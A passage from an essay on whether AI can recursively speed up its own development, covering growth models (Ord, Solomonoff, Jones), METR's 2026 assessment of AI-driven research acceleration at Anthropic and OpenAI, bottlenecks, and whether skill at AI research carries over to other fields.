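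The other assumption is that compute stays fixed. Developers have been adding compute quickly, and revenue from better AI helps pay for more. Suppose compute doubles once a year and r is below 1. The AI workforce then doubles once a year from the new chips, plus once for every doubling of A. Each doubling of the workforce brings r doublings of A, so if A settles into doubling a times a year, a must equal r × (1 + a). That gives one doubling a year if r is 0.5, three if r is 0.75, and nine, or a 512-fold improvement every year, if r is 0.9. So an r slightly below 1 is enough for very fast progress as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. "Fading" means only that progress would slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed.

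Forethought's example of an r above 1 is the long run of human history. Twice as many people could do twice as much farming and also think of better ways to farm, so food production more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. That acceleration ended when richer societies began having fewer children and extra output no longer led to more people. The matching link for AI is L = C × A, which is closer to arithmetic than to a decision about family size. It holds as long as the owners of the chips use them to run more AI researchers and those researchers have something useful to do.

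### Improvement comes in rounds

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement went straight back into research. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and often train a new model before the improvement can help them find the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI they may last months or years, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

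Suppose A starts at 1 and always grows by A squared per unit of time. If it grows continuously, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it grows in rounds that each take one unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round, but it is still finite after every round. A faster growth rule would not change that, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each round adds a finite amount.

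Infinity in finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds in finite time. Ord's theorem says that A gets there if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many ever-shorter stretches of a track.
2. A itself has no upper limit, so the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any number. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

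Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the first fails, the process completes only finitely many rounds by any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

To meet the first condition, generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Generations that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would together take an unlimited time. The second condition is much easier to meet, because gains that shrink in the same way still add up to an unlimited total.

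Two examples from Ord show that the line is sharp, and that whether A becomes infinite has little to do with how fast it grows. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This fails the first condition, so A never becomes infinite, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after the fourth round, which ends in the 25th month. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This meets both conditions, so A reaches infinity after about 100 years, but ten years before then it has risen by only about 225. People living through the first process would find it far more explosive than the second.

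### Solomonoff's halving

The best-known process that meets both conditions comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time the next doubling takes. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, as with Chalmers's machines that double in speed. Computing would become infinitely fast after four years.

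*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a slightly richer model, in which society spends a fixed amount each year on artificial computer scientists. The cost of computing power halves every four years when only human computer scientists are working on it, and every two years once there are as many artificial ones. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the combined community grows to infinity in about 11 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth of that only delays this to about 21 years, because most of the growth comes from the falling price.

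Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he expected a community at least 100 times as large as the human one. He considered the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially the weakest. Costs had fallen that way until then only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

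In Jones's terms, Solomonoff assumed a λ of 1 and a β of zero, meaning that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress and problems never get harder. Bloom and colleagues' figures rule out a β of zero for chips. But r for chips was about 5 by the rough calculation above, so the rising difficulty of research alone would not stop Solomonoff's loop, although the years needed to build new chip factories could.

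### When rounds cannot get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop, and a better method of pre-training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software that wraps around a model in seconds. But the fast loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its wrapper without changing the model inside will probably soon run out of improvements.

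A minimum time per round would prevent the runaway growth in the first row of the table. In that row, r is 1.5 and the doublings take 6 months, then 5, then a little over 4, and so on, until A becomes infinite in month 38. Now suppose that each doubling is one round and no round can take less than three months. The fifth doubling reaches that minimum, and every later one also takes three months. The first ten doublings take 37 months instead of 31, so the minimum delays a thousandfold gain by only six months. After that, A still becomes 16 times as large every year, which is very fast exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite.

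Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth depends on how much each round achieves. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each adds a fixed percentage, as in the example, growth becomes exponential. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth stays faster than exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and describes four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off as the technology approaches some limit. On that account, self-improvement would accelerate only during the shift from human to machine speed.

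Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which each improvement feeds back into research only after a delay. The model's reproduction number has the same threshold as Yudkowsky's k, so extra gains build on themselves when it is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. For the AI workforce in Jones's equation, this number equals λ/β, which is r. More compute and staff speed up progress without changing the number, so fast progress does not prove that the process is self-sustaining. The delay limits how fast an extra gain can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a development cycle takes nine months, the gain can grow by at most 50% every nine months, however much research the laboratory does in that time. The late neutrons in Fermi's reactor similarly slowed the reaction's growth without changing k.

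Burtsev's model also includes several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A calculation based on a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

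So it is risky to infer an explosion from a rising growth rate. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise 310-fold in a year, and its doubling time would keep falling towards zero. But if each round of improvement took a month, the measure would never reach infinity. Doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain, so it can shrink even if the rounds don't get shorter.

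### More researchers or better ones?

In most of these models, A stands for efficiency. After A doubles ten times on fixed compute, there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord points out that these models describe a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the labour version as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that would help more.

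That argument about speed is reasonable, but it does not show that greater efficiency would bring every kind of ability. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, in fields where no computer can check the answers, so A could rise rapidly while the AI stayed worse than people at some important kinds of work.

The value of λ is also uncertain when the researchers are machines. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff suggested that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they know instead of communicating through speech. That would put λ above 1, which is outside the range in Jones's model of human researchers. But a thousand copies of one model might keep producing the same idea, which would lower λ. We can't settle this with data on human research teams. AI research also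 needs compute both to run the researchers and to do experiments, and a shortage of compute would weaken the feedback.

λ and β can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which progress feeds itself for a while and then stalls. If training a model involves two procedures that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the other becomes a bottleneck. A tenfold improvement in the first makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement brings the total only to 1.98. Progress also stalls when a procedure nears its own limit. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. In both cases, early measurements would show excellent returns before progress stalled.

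A model can still be useful if it fits only part of the curve. Many processes that grow exponentially at first later flatten into an S-shape, and Ord expects any growth towards infinity to do the same. If it flattened only after A had risen a millionfold, the equation would still have been right about most of what mattered. But the early part of the curve does not show where the flattening will begin. Ord proves that, unless one assumes a particular form for the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because slow growth can later speed up and fast growth can later slow down.

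A measured r above 1 is therefore limited evidence that progress will accelerate, and the measurements themselves are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement between experts to these poor measurements, and argues that empirical work based on Jones's equation has so far used flawed data and models. Generation time should be easier to observe than r, since a company knows when it started and finished training each model. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading developers to report it.

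## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outsiders from METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR is a non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. People have since argued about how much of that speed-up AI caused, and whether the pace will double again.

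### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try them.

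The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on such tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, so the older one was roughly 15.

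The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny says METR offers two possible reasons. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would make Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was.

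METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though this is an uncertain judgement. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then have been making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

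Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic redacted it because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. The 80% figure is better than an outsider's guess, because it reflects the judgement of people who saw more than they could publish, but it is much weaker evidence than data that others can analyse.

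### A lasting change or a single jump?

A rise in scores over one year could come from a steady increase in speed or from a single large advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump, in which Anthropic made one big step with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against this, because those models continued along the steeper trend.

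However, progress could have both jumped and sped up. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model raised this to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double speed only recently.

The scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that does not involve AI doing research. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI had got a year earlier. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's scores sped up by about the same amount in mid-to-late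 2024, after it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change that year. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because agents were not yet good enough.

Other data fit this explanation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The explanation would also help account for METR's lower figure across all developers, because if OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, the "before" period would include some of the faster progress.

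METR's unpublished evidence may answer nostalgebraist's objection, but the published evidence does not. The two explanations predict different trends in Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic got a one-off boost from a new training method, its scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year until the method stops producing gains. If AI is driving the speed-up and the feedback is strong, the rise should accelerate again as newer models take over more of the research.

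That second bend may be hard to see because models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and a test that models nearly always pass cannot separate a good model from a better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

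### The companies' own figures

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company had earlier said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

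Until June 2026, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

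In January agents mostly wrote code, but by August they were also giving technical help and monitoring training runs. Fewer researchers asked for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen so far. Active experimenters ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. OpenAI adds that its compute also grew a great deal over the same period, so the increase in experiments cannot all be attributed to agents.

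Anthropic has a formal reason to measure the speed-up because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided the speed-up is plausibly due to AI.

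In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

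In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The announcement therefore adds little to METR's measurement, but it shows that the company expects the speed-up to reach a factor of two or more.

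### From more code to better models

A researcher who writes code eight times as fast produces less than eight times as much research, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. When AI makes code easier to write, people also change what they decide to write. They might finish many extra tasks that were not worth doing before, which would raise their measured speed much more than the value of their work. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users.

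An Anthropic researcher told METR's interviewers that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. The researcher said the gain would be large if the skipped ideas were as promising as the others, but that people presumably tried their best ideas first, so the extra experiments are probably worth less on average.

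Even so, eight times as much code may imply a substantial gain. Kwa (2026), at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure and concluded that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In one common type of model, output is a weighted product of its inputs. If code has a weight of one-third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If code has a weight of one-half, output rises 2.8-fold. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. This assumption is weak because agents can easily produce long-winded code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

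Researchers' own estimates are higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff reported working, on average, about 12 times as fast with its best internal model. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, broad questions and framing, and noted from its own research that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

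Yet a twelvefold gain for each researcher is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra explains this by working backwards from the doubling. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

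Software progress depends in turn on research labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have also used up more of the easy ideas, and Cotra estimates that they need about a tenfold gain in productivity today. Each researcher would then do ten days' work in a day, which is worth much more than hiring nine colleagues who would all have to coordinate.

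Ten is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but both numbers are rough, and Cotra's depends on compute for experiments not having sped up as well. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is unchanged, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. With this correction, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

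METR's confident statement about compute was about training models, so it doesn't settle Tadepalli's argument, which is about compute for research. Anthropic's records of how it used its chips could show who is right. The answer matters because acceleration is self-sustaining only if it doesn't require extra chips. If AI makes researchers faster only when the company also buys them more hardware, the pace will be limited by how fast factories can make chips.

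Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up. One researcher METR interviewed said it was probably the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year.

### How strong is the loop?

Even if AI doubles the pace of research, progress might not keep speeding up. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, and on how much of the research AI does.

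The researchers Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 for AI software. Chan and colleagues base their projection of an intelligence explosion on this estimate. Since the whole range is above 1, progress would accelerate on fixed compute once AI did all the research, but how quickly would depend heavily on r. If doubling the research workforce makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (a λ of 0.6 in Jones's equation), algorithms would have to become about 1,000 times as efficient to double the pace of progress with an r of 1.2, but only about 11 times as efficient with an r of 1.9.

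Cunningham and colleagues instead measure how much each additional unit of AI capability raises research productivity. In their calibration, the increase is about 9%, and self-sustaining acceleration would require roughly 15%. The present loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another that is 0.6 times as large, and the total comes to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. A loop like this could make AI progress much faster while staff and compute kept growing, but progress would slow down if that growth stopped. METR's doubling is compatible with such a loop.

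The two estimates describe different situations. Ho and Whitfill's r applies to a future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues' calibration describes conditions in 2026, when people still do much of it. Suppose r is 1.5 and a 1% improvement in AI adds only 0.4% to total research effort, because people and other inputs do not improve with it. The strength of the loop is then 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, as in the calibration. With full automation, the same improvement would add 1% to research effort, and the strength would be 1.5. Whitfill contributed to both lines of work, since he and Cunningham wrote the introduction to the second paper that METR published in July.

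Both numbers could be wrong. The estimate of r relies on past data, in which staff and compute grew together. If it reflects the effect of both, it is too high for a future in which only the number of AI researchers grows. Multiplying by Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour reduces a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.66 and 1.05, mostly below the threshold. This correction may be too large, because better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The 9% figure predates METR's assessment and should rise as AI takes on more kinds of research.

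In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each. In the first stage, better AI provides more research labour. A moderate rise in capability seems to have provided a lot of it, so Davidson now considers this stage much stronger than before. In the second, more labour has to produce more research overall without extra compute. Davidson reasons that compute cannot already be holding everything back, because the pace has doubled without faster growth in compute, but that it could do so later. In the third, research has to produce better models, where Davidson sees only slightly better returns than expected.

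Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is nearer than it seemed, and that an intelligence explosion after it is somewhat more likely but "far from inevitable". I find it useful to separate these claims because people often treat evidence for automation as evidence for an explosion. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make AI development two to three times as fast.

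### Bottlenecks inside AI research

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders have to judge from what is known about the research process.

Compute for experiments is the most likely constraint. An idea for improving a model is worth little until it is tested, and tests on large models use many chips. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most advanced model. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the compute used by Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for experiments on other models, so they evidently had many others waiting for chips. More automated researchers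 would add to this demand, although better ones might choose experiments that teach them more.

Some ideas also work only at large scale. Davidson points out that researchers cannot find such ideas by running more small experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips would progress much more slowly if much of algorithmic progress depends on them.

Training time limits how quickly one generation of AI can help with the next. An agent might set up an experiment in an afternoon, then wait weeks for a training run. dprkay guesses that improvements to pre-training take three to six months longer to reach finished models than improvements to later training. A better research assistant therefore speeds up some parts of development well before others.

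Data could be another limit, particularly for reinforcement learning, which requires many tasks whose results a computer can check. AI can help write these tasks, but some come from outside companies, which may lack access to a laboratory's best internal models. Developers can also make progress by devoting a larger share of training compute to reinforcement learning, but dprkay suspects that this share is already too high to double again.

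AI still does some parts of research badly. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what the agents produce. Over the six months OpenAI examined, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

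As AI takes over everything else, these remaining tasks take up more of the researchers' time and limit the speed of progress, as Thorstad described. That limit rises only if AI learns to do some of them too. The evidence shows agents succeeding at longer and harder tasks each month, but most of it comes from tasks with a clear result. The ability to decide which question is worth a month of a company's chips is harder to test and train.

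Cost may limit progress sooner. OpenAI's heaviest users doubled their daily spending on agents between 10 July and 15 August, according to dprkay's reading of the company's graph. At that rate, their spending would rise about a thousandfold in a year, which no company could afford. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the listed price, dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are possible unless agents become cheaper to run.

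### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's objection

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. The argument is that better models make researchers faster, faster researchers produce better models sooner, and those models speed researchers up even more. If the acceleration compounds like this, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

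A simple calculation shows how such dates arise. Anthropic has just made as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in two years at its old pace. Suppose the pace doubles again each time it makes that much further progress. The next stretch would take 12 months, the one after it six, and so on, halving each time as Solomonoff's doublings did, so all of them together would fit within two years. The fourth would take six weeks, which is less time than it now takes to train a single large model. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's reasoning, which gives an even earlier date, but both assume that the speed-up will repeat.

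The extrapolation deserves more weight than a typical forecast because the speed-up has already surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. But one measured doubling, whose causes are disputed, is very little to extrapolate from. Cotra's own calculation also implies that, as ideas get harder to find, AI has to make researchers ever more productive just to keep progress at its new speed, and that these gains have to grow faster still to speed progress up again.

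In 2014, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, centred a sceptical case on that difficulty. He argued that designing a mind twice as capable might be far more than twice as hard. If it took four times as much research, doubling research capacity would make the next mind only 1.41 times as capable. The gain after that would be 1.19-fold, and so on, and all the gains together, including the first doubling, would never exceed a factor of four. In the terms used above, r would be one-half.

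Naam also compared self-improving AI to Intel. Intel's thousands of engineers and their computers design chips better than any individual could, and they use each generation of chips to design the next. Chips got better this way for decades, which shows that a technology can help improve itself for a long time without setting off runaway progress. However, better chips did not give Intel more engineers, and its engineers still had to do the thinking. AI could remove that limit, since better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips.

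So the comparison with Intel fits AI research in 2026 better than it would fit fully automated research. For now, Naam's pessimism is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, in which the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r suggests that the feedback could sustain itself without human researchers. If that estimate holds on fixed compute, Naam was wrong about how quickly AI research gets harder, and the feedback would strengthen as AI took over the work that people still do.

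## Does skill at improving AI carry over to other fields?

If the feedback in AI research grew strong enough to sustain itself, it would produce systems that are very good at improving AI. I. J. Good assumed that such systems would also beat people at everything else. But a company could automate its own AI research and still have a model that gives poor advice on designing bridges, because knowing about bridges does not help anyone train a better model.

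### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. In their model, better algorithms can improve both, but only narrow capabilities help find the next algorithms. AI research could therefore accelerate while medicine and engineering continued at their old pace.

In the model, broad capabilities also accelerate only if they gain enough from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 10% better at medicine. Progress in medical skill then accelerates whenever progress in algorithms does. If the gain shrinks with each doubling, progress in medical skill accelerates only if algorithmic progress accelerates enough to make up for the smaller gains.

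For example, suppose algorithms improve 15% faster after every doubling. After ten doublings, they are improving four times as fast as at the start. If each doubling adds 10% less to medical skill than the one before, medical skill is then improving 1.4 times as fast as at the start. If each adds 20% less, medical skill is improving less than half as fast as at the start, even though the acceleration of AI research is self-sustaining.

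Cunningham and colleagues think the gain could shrink in fields that depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Their best guess is that the gain in overall capability has not shrunk this way so far, because scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen steadily with compute across many orders of magnitude. This mildly supports hopes of broad progress, but the index covers only abilities that someone has found a way to grade.

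They also call the split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. The skills that improve algorithms also help with most programming and a good deal of mathematics, so a narrow acceleration would probably reach those fields too. It might also become broad by accident. A system aimed only at raising benchmark scores could discover how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning after release, which would help in any field where data are scarce.

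### Why it matters who can check the answer

Developers can train a model without human examples if they have a way to check its attempts. The speed of the check matters because training this way takes a huge number of attempts. If a thousand processors each take one second to check an answer, they can check a million attempts in 17 minutes. A thousand laboratory benches that each needed a day per attempt would take nearly three years to test the same number.

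The checker's reliability matters because most attempts at hard problems are wrong. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the checker passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so about five-sixths of the answers the model learns from are wrong.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect developers to rely increasingly on checkable feedback. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In AI research, agents can quickly test whether a change helps, while biology may have to rely on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

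In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that deep learning will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. They add that a great many thinking problems can be put into this form, and that the range grows each year as developers write better tests. They accept that progress has so far favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers.

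If they are right about the range, skill at AI research could spread to other fields indirectly, as Chalmers allowed. An AI that excelled at building training tasks could write tests for chemistry or law and use them to train a specialist model. However, the specialist would be only as good as its tests. A model trained on a simulated cell can learn what biologists already know about cells and whatever follows from that, but it will also learn their mistakes.

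### One model, many subjects

Skill at improving AI may carry over to other fields because a single model now does many tasks that developers used to build separate systems for. The same model writes software, translates and answers medical questions, so improving it can help with all of these at once. Pruet and colleagues observe that large gains in mathematics, coding and writing tend to arrive together. If that continues, they expect that whoever is first to reach one important level of ability will also be first to reach many others.

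Benchmark scores support them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Across the 96 model configurations that had all twelve scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. A single common factor explained about three-quarters of the variation the benchmarks shared, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate group. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 75% of total variance, for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

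The pattern also holds across school and university subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) covers 56 of them. In many parts of psychology, history, biology, medicine and law, the ranking of models had a correlation above 0.98 with their general ranking. College mathematics was the big exception, at 0.44. Developers may have emphasized mathematics more in some models than in others, but the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause.

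These figures are weaker evidence for carry-over than they look. Newer models tend to be better at everything because developers give them more compute and more data on every subject. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the common factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share fell by 15 percentage points, to about 60%, so much of the common ability remains. But even the remaining common ability could come from developers working on all subjects in parallel. If a model's chemistry score rises because its developer bought chemistry data, the rise does not show that practice at coding improves a model's chemistry.

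There are also hints that the pattern is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so this evidence is weak. Zhu's larger and more recent sample suggests that the pattern has not weakened much.

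A more basic limitation is that all of these tests had to be gradable. The correlations show that models that do well on some gradable tasks do well on others, but not whether this holds for work that is hard to grade. Zhu's work benchmarks are closer to real jobs, but models that score well on them have not yet made much difference to most businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption could explain this as easily as a lack of ability.

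### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Results can be checked more reliably in mathematics than in any other field. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been the field's most famous open problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

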